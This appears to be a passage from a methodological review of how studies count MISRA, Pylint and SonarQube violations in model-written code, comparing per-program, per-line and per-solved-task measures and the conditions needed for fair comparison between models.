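Running the program reveals other problems. In *The Reliability Gap*, Jarrin and Antonie report that model-written C usually compiled but often leaked memory or hung when run. They also found fewer static errors, relative to the amount of code, in the output of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, than in that of dense models, which use all of it. Models of the two types also differ in age, size and training data, so the architecture may not be the cause. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) found that in C++, too, different levels of checking catch largely different classes of violation.

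Most of this evidence comes from short, standalone programs. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead tested three models, including GPT-4o, on 212 bug fixes and small improvements from eight open-source projects, one of which was the video software FFmpeg. They concluded that models were not yet effective contributors to production code.

### Why two MISRA C++ studies differ so much

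Code from the four models in the 2023-edition study had 23 to 29 violations per KLOC. The five programs in Umer's checksum study had between 217 (DeepSeek) and 1,288 (Meta AI). Their pooled rate was 494, roughly twenty times as high as in the first study, although both studies checked C++ written by popular models against a MISRA standard. The studies differ in several ways, but the published results let us rule out some explanations for the gap.

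#### Edition

Umer used the 2008 edition. According to MathWorks, the 2023 edition also incorporates AUTOSAR C++14, a set of rules from the car industry. We don't have a count for the checksum programs under the newer rules, but we can estimate how much the change could matter. Three rules produced 81 of the 155 violations: 5-0-4 on changes of sign (44), 7-1-1 on missing `const` (27), and 5-0-6 on conversion to a smaller type (10). Suppose the 2023 edition allowed all of these and we also drop the test code.

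| Violations counted | Number | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 155 | 494 |
| Outside the test code | 100 | 318 |
| Outside the test code, without the three rules | 45 | 143 |

The densities in all rows are based on the full 314 lines, including test code, so the last two are too low. Even so, 143 is five or six times the other study's figure. Over half of the remaining 45 violations involve bitwise operations on signed values, conditions that aren't Boolean, or functions in the global namespace, all of which the 2023 edition also has rules on. The change of edition could explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

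#### Checker

Differences in rule coverage can't explain this gap. The study with the low density used a complete rule set, while Umer's version of PC-lint Plus covered only part of the 2008 edition, so better coverage in Umer's study would have widened the gap.

One tool might still apply similar rules more strictly than another, so it helps that Öztop's results also come from PC-lint Plus. The 18 CRC16 programs averaged 1.3 violations outside the test code, while the six CRC functions in the checksum study averaged 11.5. Both sets of code perform nearly the same calculation, so neither the tool nor the checksum task alone produces Umer's high counts. The rule book is a likely reason for the difference, because MISRA C:2012 lets a program store the constant `0` in an unsigned variable without a `U` suffix and MISRA C++:2008 doesn't.

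#### Task

The choice of task can greatly change the number of violations. With the same models and checker, Öztop's total rose from 23 violations on CRC16 to 132 on COBS. Microsoft Copilot's count rose from 2 to 46, while Claude's fell from 7 to 3. Some of the overall increase probably comes from longer programs, so it overstates the change in violation density. But a set of 26 varied tasks probably includes many with little bit manipulation, which would lower the density compared with a study that used only checksums.

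#### Prompt

Umer asked for full compliance, while the larger study measured its four models' baseline before giving them any list of rules. If Umer's request had any effect, it should have lowered Umer's counts. The request for "popular" algorithms did lead the chatbots to add test code, but removing that code leaves most of the gap, as the table above shows. The larger study also excluded programs that failed to compile. Doing the same in the checksum study would remove DeepSeek's program and raise the pooled density from 494 to 559.

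#### Models

It seems unlikely that newer models' cleaner code explains a tenfold difference in MISRA violations. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, had 261 violations per KLOC on the checksum prompt. GPT-4.1, released about a year later, and GPT-5 were both within the range of 23 to 29, so the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 made little difference in that study.

The edition and the task are therefore the strongest candidates, but the published results can't separate their effects. Umer put the five checksum programs on GitHub, so anyone with a suitable checker could test this fairly easily by running them against MISRA C++:2023. If the density fell to around 25, the edition would be the main cause. If it stayed in the hundreds, the task would be the more likely explanation.

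### The rules that models keep breaking

Several coding patterns appear in both PC-lint Plus studies, under different rule numbers. The counts for Öztop combine the CRC16 and COBS programs and come from lists of the most common violations, so they may omit a few violations.

| Habit | Umer, C++:2008 | Öztop, C:2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one exit from a function | 1 (Rule 6-6-5) | 73 (Rule 15.5) |
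| Code visible to other files without need | 6 (Rule 3-3-1) | 23 (Rule 8.7) |
| Built-in integer type names | 3 (Rule 3-9-2) | 5 (Directive 4.6) |
| Unused variables or macros | 5 (Rule 0-1-3) | 5 (Rule 2.5) |

An early return can skip the cleanup at the end of a function. If the function has disabled interrupts or locked a shared resource, skipping the cleanup may stall the rest of the system. But a short function with nothing to clean up doesn't have this risk, and many of the 73 early returns came from simple input checks. Umer's programs had only one early-return violation, in Gemini's `main`, perhaps because their checksum functions contained few error checks.

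Functions that are visible outside their own file can clash with others of the same name when a team combines the files. Rule 8.7 covers functions and variables that are visible to other files but used in only one. Öztop describes it as a rule against variables declared outside functions, which is the subject of Rule 8.9. In a one-file program, any function without the keyword `static` can break Rule 8.7, and if the function also has no separate declaration, it breaks Rule 8.4, a required rule. The counts for the two rules are nearly equal in both tasks (6 and 5 for CRC16, 17 and 15 for COBS), as we would expect if the same functions broke both. In that case, adding `static` to each function would fix around 40 violations.

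An unused variable does no harm by itself, but it may mean the programmer forgot something. Meta AI's program, for example, never used its checksums, so in a real system it would let damaged data through.

The most common finding in LLM-CSEC, an unchecked return value, can make a program use data it never received:

```c
int age;
scanf("%d", &age);
printf("%d\n", age);
```

If the user types letters, `scanf` stores nothing and the program prints an unset variable. `scanf` reports the failure through its return value, but this code doesn't check it.

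Memory errors are rarer in the MISRA studies but usually more dangerous. In Öztop's COBS programs, PC-lint Plus reported three breaches of Rule 18.1, where pointer arithmetic could produce an invalid address. All three were in decoders, which the prompt hadn't asked for. A program that writes to such an address can corrupt other data or let an attacker take control.

Shahid and colleagues looked up how many publicly recorded vulnerabilities carried each CWE label as of October 2024. There were 10,462 for out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) and only 100 for unchecked return values (CWE-252). These counts depend partly on how people label vulnerabilities, so they are a rough guide to danger. Under the plain prompt, though, CodeQL reported unchecked return values about four times as often as out-of-bounds writes, so a total that weights the two equally mostly reflects unchecked return values.

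## Should violations be counted per program, per line or per solved task?

Umer and Öztop ranked models by total violations, while the MISRA C++:2023 study divided the total by lines of code. A longer program has more places to break a rule, so the two methods can rank the same models differently. The problem is older than language models, and *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) calls program size "the source of much confusion in software research".

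### Five measures

Suppose a model writes four programs, and a checker reports 20 violations in them:

| Program | Source lines | Violations | Passes its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 150 | 15 | Yes |

There are at least five ways to combine violation counts into one number. In the formulas, V is the number of violations in a program, L is its number of source lines, n is the number of programs, s is the number of solved tasks, and Σ means the sum over all programs.

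| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per program | ΣV / n | 5 | How much is there to review for each task? |
| Density | 1,000 × ΣV / ΣL | 100 per KLOC | How many violations come with a given amount of code? |
| Mean of the programs' densities | 1,000 × Σ(V / L) / n | 137.5 per KLOC | How concentrated are violations in a typical program? |
| Share with a violation | (programs with V > 0) / n | 75% | How often would a program fail a check that allows no violations? |
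| Violations per solved task | ΣV / s | 6.7 | How many violations come with each working program? |

A model can lower each of these measures without writing better code. It can reduce the mean per program by writing less, even if it leaves part of the task undone, and it can reduce both kinds of density by padding its programs with lines that break no rules.

The share of programs with at least one violation does not show how many violations each program contains. A model that breaks one rule in every program scores 100%, while a model that breaks fifty rules in half of its programs scores 50%. Reporting the share and the count together therefore helps, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) does. On 600 tasks chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.8 had 933 findings, and 68.5% of its C programs had at least one defect.

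Violations per solved task equals the mean per program divided by the share of tasks solved (here, 5 / 0.75), so failed tasks make the figure worse. But the penalty may be too small to matter. On Öztop's COBS task, Claude would still come first with 3 violations per working program, ahead of Gemini with 4.5 and ChatGPT with 5.3, although two of Claude's three encoders failed. A model could also improve its figure by returning an empty file, which adds few or no violations, whenever a task looks hard. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) tested five models on Java tasks, and the models' ranking by issues per passing task is almost the reverse of their ranking by density.

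### How the ranking changes with the measure

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to compare these measures on the same code. It covers 65,663 Python programs by 73 models, taken from the public archive of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems labelled easy, medium or hard. The archive has ten programs for each model and problem, and the study uses only the first.

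The researchers ran three tools on each program. Pylint is a Python checker that sorts its findings into conventions (mostly style), refactoring suggestions, warnings and errors. Radon measures length and complexity, and SonarQube reports maintainability, reliability and security issues. The researchers averaged the results over all programs, then over only the correct ones, which passed the benchmark's tests. For the correct programs, they also calculated densities by dividing total findings by total source lines.

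The models differed more in style and maintainability than in reliability. SonarQube found almost no security issues, probably because contest problems rarely involve files, passwords or databases. More accurate models tended to write longer code with more style findings. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, more accurate models tended to have fewer findings.

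The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is more useful for understanding the measures than for judging current models. The table covers correct programs written for hard tasks by the most accurate model from each of ten organisations.

| Model | Source lines | Pylint findings per program | Pylint findings per 100 lines | SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
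| o3 | 35.90 | 9.71 | 27.04 | 5.91 |
| Mistral-Large | 32.31 | 10.23 | 31.67 | 8.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.28 | 12.36 | 45.31 | 3.13 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 45.87 | 12.49 | 27.23 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.08 | 13.40 | 31.84 | 4.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.05 | 13.87 | 33.78 | 5.80 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 43.61 | 14.98 | 34.34 | 4.92 |
| Kimi-k1.6 | 42.05 | 15.25 | 36.27 | 5.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.72 | 15.96 | 41.22 | 5.58 |
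| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 46.68 | 59.42 | 127.28 | 4.68 |

Claude Opus 4 has slightly fewer Pylint findings per program than Grok-3-Mini, and the two rank third and fourth. Per 100 source lines, Claude has 45.31 findings and Grok has 27.23, which moves Claude to ninth and Grok to second. The ranking changes because Claude's programs average 27 source lines and Grok's average 46. Adding about 18 clean lines to each of Claude's programs would match Grok's density, but it would give a reviewer more to read without fixing any of the findings.

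Much of the difference in program length probably comes from Claude's habit of writing compact code rather than from its solving easier problems, because its programs are also much shorter when we include the wrong ones (30 source lines against 45). I see no good reason to count that habit against a model. For someone who wants a given task done, violations per program is the more relevant figure here, and the two models are about equal by that measure.

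The choice of checker matters at least as much as the choice of denominator. Claude has the second-highest violation density under Pylint and o3 the lowest, but they swap positions under SonarQube. Most of Claude's Pylint findings (10.58 of 12.36) are about conventions. OpenReasoning-Nemotron's high total is mostly warnings, at nearly one per source line. These seem to come from a single formatting habit, such as indenting by the wrong number of spaces, which Pylint reports separately for each line.

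#### Harder tasks, lower densities

The two measures can also give opposite results for the same model. Qwen3's correct programs average 5.19 Pylint findings on easy tasks and 13.87 on hard ones, so its code seems to get worse as the tasks get harder. But its findings per 100 source lines fall from 45.68 to 33.78, which suggests the opposite. All ten models in the table have more findings per program on hard tasks than on easy ones, but fewer per line.

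One likely reason is that some Pylint findings, such as a missing description at the top of the file, occur at most once per file. If each Qwen3 program had two such findings, plus 29 others for every 100 source lines, the easy programs, at 11 lines, would average 5.3 findings, and the hard ones, at 41 lines, would average 13.9. Both figures are close to the real averages, although the same formula gives 9.4 for medium tasks, where the real average is 10.24. If this explanation is right, Qwen3 follows the rules about equally well on easy and hard tasks, and its density falls because longer programs spread the fixed findings over more lines.

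From easy to hard tasks, SonarQube's maintainability density rises for four of the ten models and falls for six, mostly by small amounts, so it shows no such general fall. This fits the explanation if fewer of SonarQube's findings are the kind that occur once per file.

Violation density therefore still depends on program length, which it is meant to correct for, so comparing the densities of a 60-line checksum program and a large project could mislead. Studies that relate checker findings to faults often control for length in a regression instead.

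### Which lines count?

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes many comments. Its correct programs on hard tasks average 39 source lines, but 75 lines in total once we include comments and blank lines. DeepSeek-R1 writes almost no comments, and its programs average 42 source lines and 49 in total. The order of these two models depends on which lines go into the denominator:

| Pylint findings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
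|---|---|---|
| Per program | 15.96 | 13.40 |
| Per 100 source lines | 41.2 | 31.8 |
| Per 100 lines of any kind | 21.2 | 27.6 |

Leaving out comments and blank lines, as Huang and colleagues did, prevents them from padding the line count, but a model can still split one statement over several lines or add variables it doesn't need. Counting logical lines (roughly, statements) solves the problem of split statements but not that of unneeded variables.

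A per-line rate should also count violations and lines over the same text. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) divided the number of violations found by Flake8, a Python style checker, by the number of logical lines. Claude Haiku 4.5's code had 44.5 violations per 100 logical lines, but 98.4% of them concerned whitespace, and nearly all of those were stray spaces on blank lines. Blank lines don't count as logical lines, so each one could add a violation without adding to the line count. Without the whitespace rules, the rate was 0.57 per 100 logical lines.

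Pylint's score, which many programmers treat as a mark out of ten, depends on the number of findings per statement. By default, Pylint counts each error as five findings, divides the total by the number of statements, multiplies by ten, and subtracts the result from ten. A program with 20 statements and four style findings scores 8. Adding 20 statements with no findings raises the score to 9.

#### Longer code can pass for cleaner code

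Padding can be unintentional. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira (2026) had GPT-5.4 solve the 164 HumanEval tasks under various prompts. In one prompt, he asked the model in a single line to avoid code smells. In a richer version, he explained this with constraints and acceptance criteria. With the richer prompt, Pylint's convention findings fell 21%, from 0.67 to 0.53 per ten lines.

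But the programs also grew, from about 17 lines to 22. Multiplying density by length gives about 1.2 convention findings per program under both prompts. Pereira argues that dividing by lines shows that length alone didn't produce the improvements. For this prompt, though, the growth in length accounts for the whole drop. (The result was better for the prompts about error handling, where the richer version cut density by 26% and the implied number of findings by 19%.)

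Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. When Siddeeq and colleagues added a security instruction to their prompt, all seven models wrote longer programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violations per 100 logical lines rose only from 42.2 to 44.8, but its programs grew from 21 logical lines to 28, so its violations per program rose by almost half. Someone who counted only violations would have concluded that the instruction made the model's style much worse.

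These cases are a good reason to publish the violation count, the density and the average program length together. Any two of them give the third, at least approximately, and a reader can see whether a change comes from the number of violations or from the amount of code.

### One total or an average of densities?

In the example with four programs, dividing total violations by total lines gave 100 per KLOC, while averaging the four densities gave 137.5. The first figure is also an average of the densities, but weighted by program length. The 150-line program has three quarters of the lines, so it gets three quarters of the weight. In the plain average it gets a quarter, the same as the ten-line program, whose density is 400 per KLOC.

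Researchers in other fields disagree about whether to average ratios or divide one total by another. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes averaging normalised values as a surprisingly common error in computing research. In its example, averaging the ratios makes a system look 2.6 times faster than the baseline, and averaging the inverted ratios makes it look 2.6 times slower. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010), on citation statistics, argues for equal weights because dividing one total by another gives some fields more influence than others. But it accepts that a plain average makes little sense for some quantities, such as income per person across countries of very different sizes.

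For model-written code, the answer depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company estimating the clean-up for 100,000 lines it expects a model to write should use the totals. A researcher who chose 26 tasks to represent different kinds of work may not want the longest program to dominate, and could average the densities instead. The average is more sensitive to very short programs, since a two-line function with one violation has a density of 500 per KLOC. Huang and colleagues used totals and acknowledge that this gives longer programs more weight.

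### Why wrong programs can look clean

A program that does nothing breaks very few rules. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which was asked to create a set of files containing random numbers. The model's first program worked but handled file paths insecurely. After the researchers applied a method meant to make the model's code more secure, the new program had only its import lines and a function header, so a security checker would find nothing wrong with it.

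The researchers tested four methods of this kind and manually inspected programs that had worked before a method was applied but failed afterwards. Removed code accounted for 60 to 92% of these failures, depending on the method.

Models that rarely solve the task can still do well on lint checks. In the LeetCode study by Arefin, Stable-Code-Instruct-3B had a mean correctness of 0.7%, but it had the best code structure score of the nine models, and 83.2% of its programs passed the lint checks. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had a mean correctness of 22.2%, but 49.3% of its programs passed. Many of the study's lint warnings were about printing and logging, so a leftover `print` may have been enough to make a working program fail the checks.

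In Huang and colleagues' results, including wrong programs also changes how two models rank. Over all programs for hard tasks, Mistral-Large has the fewest Pylint findings, with 7.96 per program against 9.55 for o3. Among correct programs, o3 has fewer, with 9.71 against 10.23. Mistral-Large's correct programs average 32 source lines and all its programs average 26, so its wrong programs must average fewer than 26, and many of them are probably incomplete.

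But most of the strong models in the table show the opposite pattern. For seven of the ten, the average number of findings on hard tasks falls when we drop the wrong programs. Gemini's average, for example, falls from 18.22 to 15.96, and its average program length falls from 46 source lines to 39. A likely explanation is that these models usually finish their programs but fail on the problems that need the most code. Including wrong programs can therefore lower or raise a model's average number of findings, depending on whether its failures are mostly unfinished programs or long, mistaken ones.

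### Why correct programs are not a fair sample either

Analysing only correct programs removes the empty functions, but then each model's average covers a different set of tasks. Suppose models A and B solve the same ten easy tasks with 5 violations each, and B also solves ten hard tasks with 14 each. The correct-only averages are 5 for A and 9.5 for B, so B looks worse only because it solved the hard tasks too.

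*EffiBench* (2024) describes this bias in a study of how fast model-written programs run. The weaker models it tested could solve only relatively simple problems, where efficient code is easier to write, so their correct programs had an unfair advantage.

The bias can go the other way with Pylint densities. All ten models in the table have higher densities on easy tasks, so a weak model that solves mostly easy tasks would have a low count per program but a high density. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by reporting easy, medium and hard tasks separately, but "hard" still covers a wide range of problems. A model that solves few hard tasks also contributes few programs, so its average for them is less stable.

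The models in that study may not have all attempted the same tasks. If all 73 had answered all 1,055 problems, there would be 77,015 programs, but the study has 85% of that number.

#### Comparing only the tasks that every model solved

The usual remedy is to keep only the tasks that all the models solved. Each model then contributes one working program for each of the same tasks. In the example with models A and B, this leaves the ten easy tasks, and both models average 5 violations per program.

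Siddeeq and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 185 Python tasks. Each model worked under two prompts, which gave 14 combinations of model and prompt. Each combination solved between 139 and 183 tasks, but only 120 tasks were solved by all 14. The researchers compared the code for those 120, task by task, and found that no model was best on every measure.

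Removing the bias does not always change the ranking. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) measured the speed of data-science code from several models. Kimi-K2.5 solved only 40.2% of the tasks, the lowest share among the leading models, but had the highest efficiency score on those it solved. Easier tasks, the source of the bias *EffiBench* described, can't explain its lead, because Kimi also ranked first on the 131 tasks that all six models in a closer comparison had solved, with 76.7% against 73.5% for GPT-5.4.

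With this method, one weak model can remove many tasks from the comparison. In Siddeeq and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved 183 tasks under the ordinary prompt, and both solved 181 of the same tasks. The common set of 120 leaves out 61 tasks on which these two could have been compared. Most of those 61 are probably harder than average, and they may be the ones where differences in code quality matter most.

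Comparing two models at a time keeps more tasks. But each pair has its own set of tasks, so the results may not fit into a single ranking. Model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. For a study of many models, it seems best to publish the ranking on the common set and add pairwise results for the strongest models.

#### Counting tasks solved without a violation

Gou and colleagues, for MISRA C, and Dai and colleagues, for security, instead count the share of all tasks that a model solves with no findings. Solving only easy tasks then gives a model no advantage.

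Measuring security and correctness together can reverse a result. Dai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to test PromSec, a method that revises the prompt after a checker finds a weakness. The share of programs in which the security checker Bandit found nothing rose from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed their tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that both passed and had no findings from any of three checkers fell from 32% to 24%.

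This measure works best with a short list of serious rules. If all of MISRA C++:2023 were enabled, a single use of `int` could disqualify a working program, and a model that broke one advisory rule in every program would score the same as a model that solved nothing.

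## What must be held equal for two models to be compared fairly?

Suppose two models solve the same tasks in programs of about the same length, and one model's programs have half as many violations as the other's. The difference may still come from the prompt, the models' settings or the checker, so a researcher has to keep all of these equal to attribute it to the models.

### The same request

Asking a model for MISRA-compliant code tests how well it follows that instruction, while describing only the task shows what it does by default. Umer and Öztop both asked for full compliance, so their rankings may not hold for a programmer who never mentions MISRA. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* has a better design because it gives results both with and without rules in the prompt.

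A general request for good code can increase the number of maintainability issues. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) added quality instructions to the prompts of four models. With one call per task, the number of these issues rose for every model.

Researchers can't always give every model an identically worded prompt. Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, gave 460 Python and Java tasks to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude did not reliably return a complete class when told to write self-contained code, so they reworded that instruction for it. The change is defensible, but it may affect the findings, so anyone comparing Claude with the other two models should know about it.

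The language of the prompt can change how models compare. In the same study, the researchers translated each task into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Claude had the highest pass rate on the Java tasks with English prompts (37%, against 33% for GPT and 26% for DeepSeek) but the lowest with Hindi prompts (18%), while the other two models' rates hardly changed. In Python, Flake8 reported more findings for all three models when the prompt was not in English, though most of the extra findings were minor.

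### The same settings

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) found that 304 of 692 projects left it unset somewhere in their code. The model then runs at the provider's default, which differs between models and can change without notice. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) fixed the temperature at 0.2 and the maximum reply length at 4,096 tokens for all three models they tested. The same length limit may still cut off a wordy model's program and never affect a terse one's.

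Many models also let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, ran GPT-5 at four levels of effort on over 4,400 Java tasks. Its pass rate rose from about 75% at the lowest level to 82% at the highest, and its issues per solved task rose from 3.90 to 5.50. Issues per line stayed about the same, so the extra issues came from longer programs. Sonar had earlier reported that GPT-5 at the lowest level had nearly twice as many issues per solved task as Claude Sonnet 4, a gap whose size evidently depends on the level chosen for GPT-5.

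Open models have another setting, quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Melin, Torek and colleagues (2026), in *Precision or Peril*, ran four small models at three levels of precision on 563 Python tasks and checked the code with SonarQube. Adding up the issues from their two benchmarks gives these totals:

| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|
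| CodeLlama 7B | 142 | 90 | 165 |
| WizardCoder 7B | 150 | 134 | 154 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 222 | 224 | 130 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 256 | 59 | 122 |

The order at 4 bits is the reverse of the order without quantisation. Some of this may be chance, because each model wrote only one program per task. The models are also old and weak (StarCoder2 solved about 1% of the tasks), so the totals mostly come from broken code. They still show that a researcher who reports only the name "StarCoder2 7B", without the quantisation level, has not fully described what was tested.

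### The same tools and budget

A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run commands and call other programs, which may include the checker. According to Sonar's *LTA to LTA release notes*, version 2026.5 of SonarQube introduced Sonar Vortex, which analyses an agent's code within seconds so that the agent can avoid adding issues. If only one of two agents has this tool, comparing their SonarQube issue counts mostly measures which agent had access to SonarQube.

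Kadam found that returning an analyser's findings to the model gave better results than sampling several programs and keeping the best, but only on the analyser's own issue counts. A language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. It is therefore safer to score agents with a checker that none of them could use.

The models must also be allowed the same number of attempts, so an agent that makes sixteen calls should be compared with a rival that can also make sixteen. Kadam gave ten techniques the same number of calls (four, eight or sixteen) and found that much of the improvement earlier studies had credited to clever prompting or reviewer agents came from the extra calls.

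Researchers cannot control some of these conditions when they test commercial products. Da Mota and Gama (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, had Lovable, v0 and Replit each build the same wildlife-spotting website three times from one prompt. None of the three publishes version numbers, so the researchers recorded the dates instead. They also suspected, without evidence, that free accounts might get a weaker model at busy times. Their results compare the products during two weeks of May 2026, and the underlying models may account for only part of the differences.

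### The same checker, version and rules

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) ran two checkers on ten projects generated with Cursor, an AI IDE, to study their design issues. CodeScene reported 1,305 issues and SonarQube reported 4,805.

The same change can also raise one checker's issue count and lower another's. When Afrin and colleagues switched GPT-4o mini's prompts from English to Spanish or Italian, Pylint reported more breaches of Python's style conventions, but SonarCloud (the online version of SonarQube) reported fewer code smells.

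Like the corrections to MISRA C++:2023, an update to SonarQube can change the number of issues reported for the same code. SonarQube used to list some findings as security hotspots, which are places a person should review, separately from bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells. As of version 2026.5, Sonar is phasing hotspots out, and the rules that produced them now report vulnerabilities or code smells. Da Mota and Gama listed 46 hotspots separately from their issue totals. If the new version turned each one into an issue, Replit's total would rise from 463 to 493, and Lovable's only from 390 to 396.

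Even the version number may not identify the rules. New installations of SonarQube 2026.5 have a new default rule set, which Sonar recommends to teams that want fewer issues, while upgraded servers keep their old one. Two laboratories could therefore both report "SonarQube 2026.5, default rules" and get different counts from the same files. Relying on the default is common. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), for example, did so for Python. Publishing the list of active rules along with the version would make clear which rules were used.

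Afrin and colleagues left out CheckStyle, a Java style checker, because its output depends heavily on rules that each team sets for itself. They wanted to measure the effect of the prompt's language without adding the effect of their own configuration. That precaution is reasonable, but Pylint and SonarQube are configurable too, and someone also chose their defaults. A published CheckStyle configuration would be just as fair if it were fixed before anyone saw the results and applied to every program.

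### When one rule decides the ranking

Lovable had by far the highest density of issues in da Mota and Gama's study, but 204 of its 390 issues came from a single SonarQube rule, S1874, which flags outdated functions.

| | v0 | Replit | Lovable | Lovable without S1874 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 254 | 463 | 390 | 186 |
| Issues per KLOC | 9.2 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 10.9 |

Without that rule, Lovable's density is close to the others'. Its total also falls below v0's, unless more than 68 of v0's issues came from the same rule. That is unlikely, because da Mota and Gama found that no single problem dominated v0's issues.

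Warnings had a similar effect in the Python study by Huang and colleagues. OpenReasoning-Nemotron ranked last of the ten models by density of Pylint findings on hard tasks because of its warnings. If we remove warnings for all ten models, it moves up to sixth, and Mistral-Large replaces o3 in first place.

A study should therefore list violations by rule, then repeat the ranking with the most frequently broken rule removed for every model. If the order stays the same, the ranking describes a broad difference between the models. If the order changes, the useful result is the specific habit, such as "Lovable often calls outdated functions", which a team may be able to fix with one instruction. The original count is still correct, and it matters to someone who has to replace 204 outdated calls.

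Counting the distinct rules each model broke also limits the effect of repetition. Lovable and v0 each broke 24 rules and Replit broke 35, but Replit wrote the most code, so it had the most chances to break a new one.

### Who chooses the weights?

The obvious remedy for a total that treats trivial and serious findings alike is to give the serious ones more weight, but then somebody has to choose the numbers. In Öztop's COBS task, ChatGPT had 9 required and 7 advisory violations, and GitHub Copilot had 2 and 27:

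| Weight of a required violation | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 29 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 34 | 33 |

ChatGPT ranks ahead of GitHub Copilot if violations of required rules count double, but behind it if they count triple. MISRA's categories define which rules a team may break and how, but they provide no basis for choosing between these two weights.

Checkers with built-in severities already include such choices. In SonarQube, Sonar assigns each rule a severity, from "info" to "blocker", for the aspects of quality it affects. A program's security rating then depends only on its worst issue. According to Sonar's *metrics definition*, one blocker gives an E, the lowest grade, while any number of issues one level down gives a D.

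Programs with the same letter grade can also differ in quality. All nine programs in Szych and Schwerk's study got an A for maintainability, although SonarQube found between 1 and 11 code smells in each. Across three programs per model, Claude Opus 4's code had 24 smells and GPT-4.1's had 14, but SonarQube estimated that GPT-4.1's would take longer to fix (142 minutes against 107).

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every measure separate. This is usually the best choice for a published comparison, because readers can apply weights that suit their own projects. If a study reports a weighted score, the researchers should fix the weights in advance and show whether other plausible weights change how the models rank.

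### Programs that don't compile

SonarCloud needs compiled code to analyse Java, so Afrin and colleagues skipped every program that failed to compile. This removed about half the Java programs for most combinations of model and prompt language, but two thirds for Claude with Hindi prompts. The researchers advise caution with that result because the programs that compiled may be simpler.

Szych and Schwerk repaired their programs by hand instead. Only two of the nine ran as the models had written them. The researchers fixed whatever stopped a program from running, but corrected logic errors only if the error message made the solution obvious. DeepSeek's programs ended up with the fewest code smells, 9 in total, but they had needed the most repairs, 13 against 9 for Claude and 1 for GPT. The smell counts alone don't show how much repair each model's code needed.

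A missing header or import is easier to handle because a script can add the same standard headers to every model's files, without case-by-case judgement. Whatever the method, the study should report how many of each model's programs it dropped or repaired.

### Tasks the model has seen before

If a task and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. Its violation count then partly reflects the style of whoever wrote the original.

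In Kadam's study, the choice of tasks changed the conclusion about correctness. On HumanEval+, an old benchmark that current models have probably seen, giving the model an analyser's findings lowered the pass rate by up to 9.94 percentage points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

Recent tasks are the safest choice because models are less likely to have memorised their solutions. Szych and Schwerk used an older university assignment, building an evolutionary tree from DNA, but they picked one with an uncommon topic and no solution on its official page. This reduces the risk of memorised answers but does not eliminate it.

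### How many runs, and of how many tasks?

Lovable's three websites were almost the same size, but had 59, 167 and 164 issues. A researcher who had generated only the first would have found 10 issues per KLOC and ranked Lovable level with Replit. Another who had generated only the second would have found 29. (Lovable's starting template carried two different dates across the three runs, so an update may explain part of the gap.)

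Repeating each task shows how much a model's output varies, but the repeats are not independent evidence about other tasks. If a task involves a lot of bit manipulation, all 20 of a model's attempts at it will probably have many violations. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the within-task correlation. The correlation is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if every attempt at a task has the same number of violations.

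The 26-task MISRA study had 20 runs per task, or 520 for each model and prompt. Suppose the within-task correlation was 0.5. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average, is then:

```text
design effect = 1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation
              = 1 + 19 × 0.5
              = 10.5
```

The 520 runs carry about as much information as 50 independent ones (520 divided by 10.5). A researcher who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error about three times too small (the square root of 10.5 is 3.2).

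The same formula shows how best to spend a budget:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| 26 | 5 | 130 | 43 |
| 26 | 20 | 520 | 50 |
| 26 | 100 | 2,600 | 51 |
| 104 | 5 | 520 | 173 |

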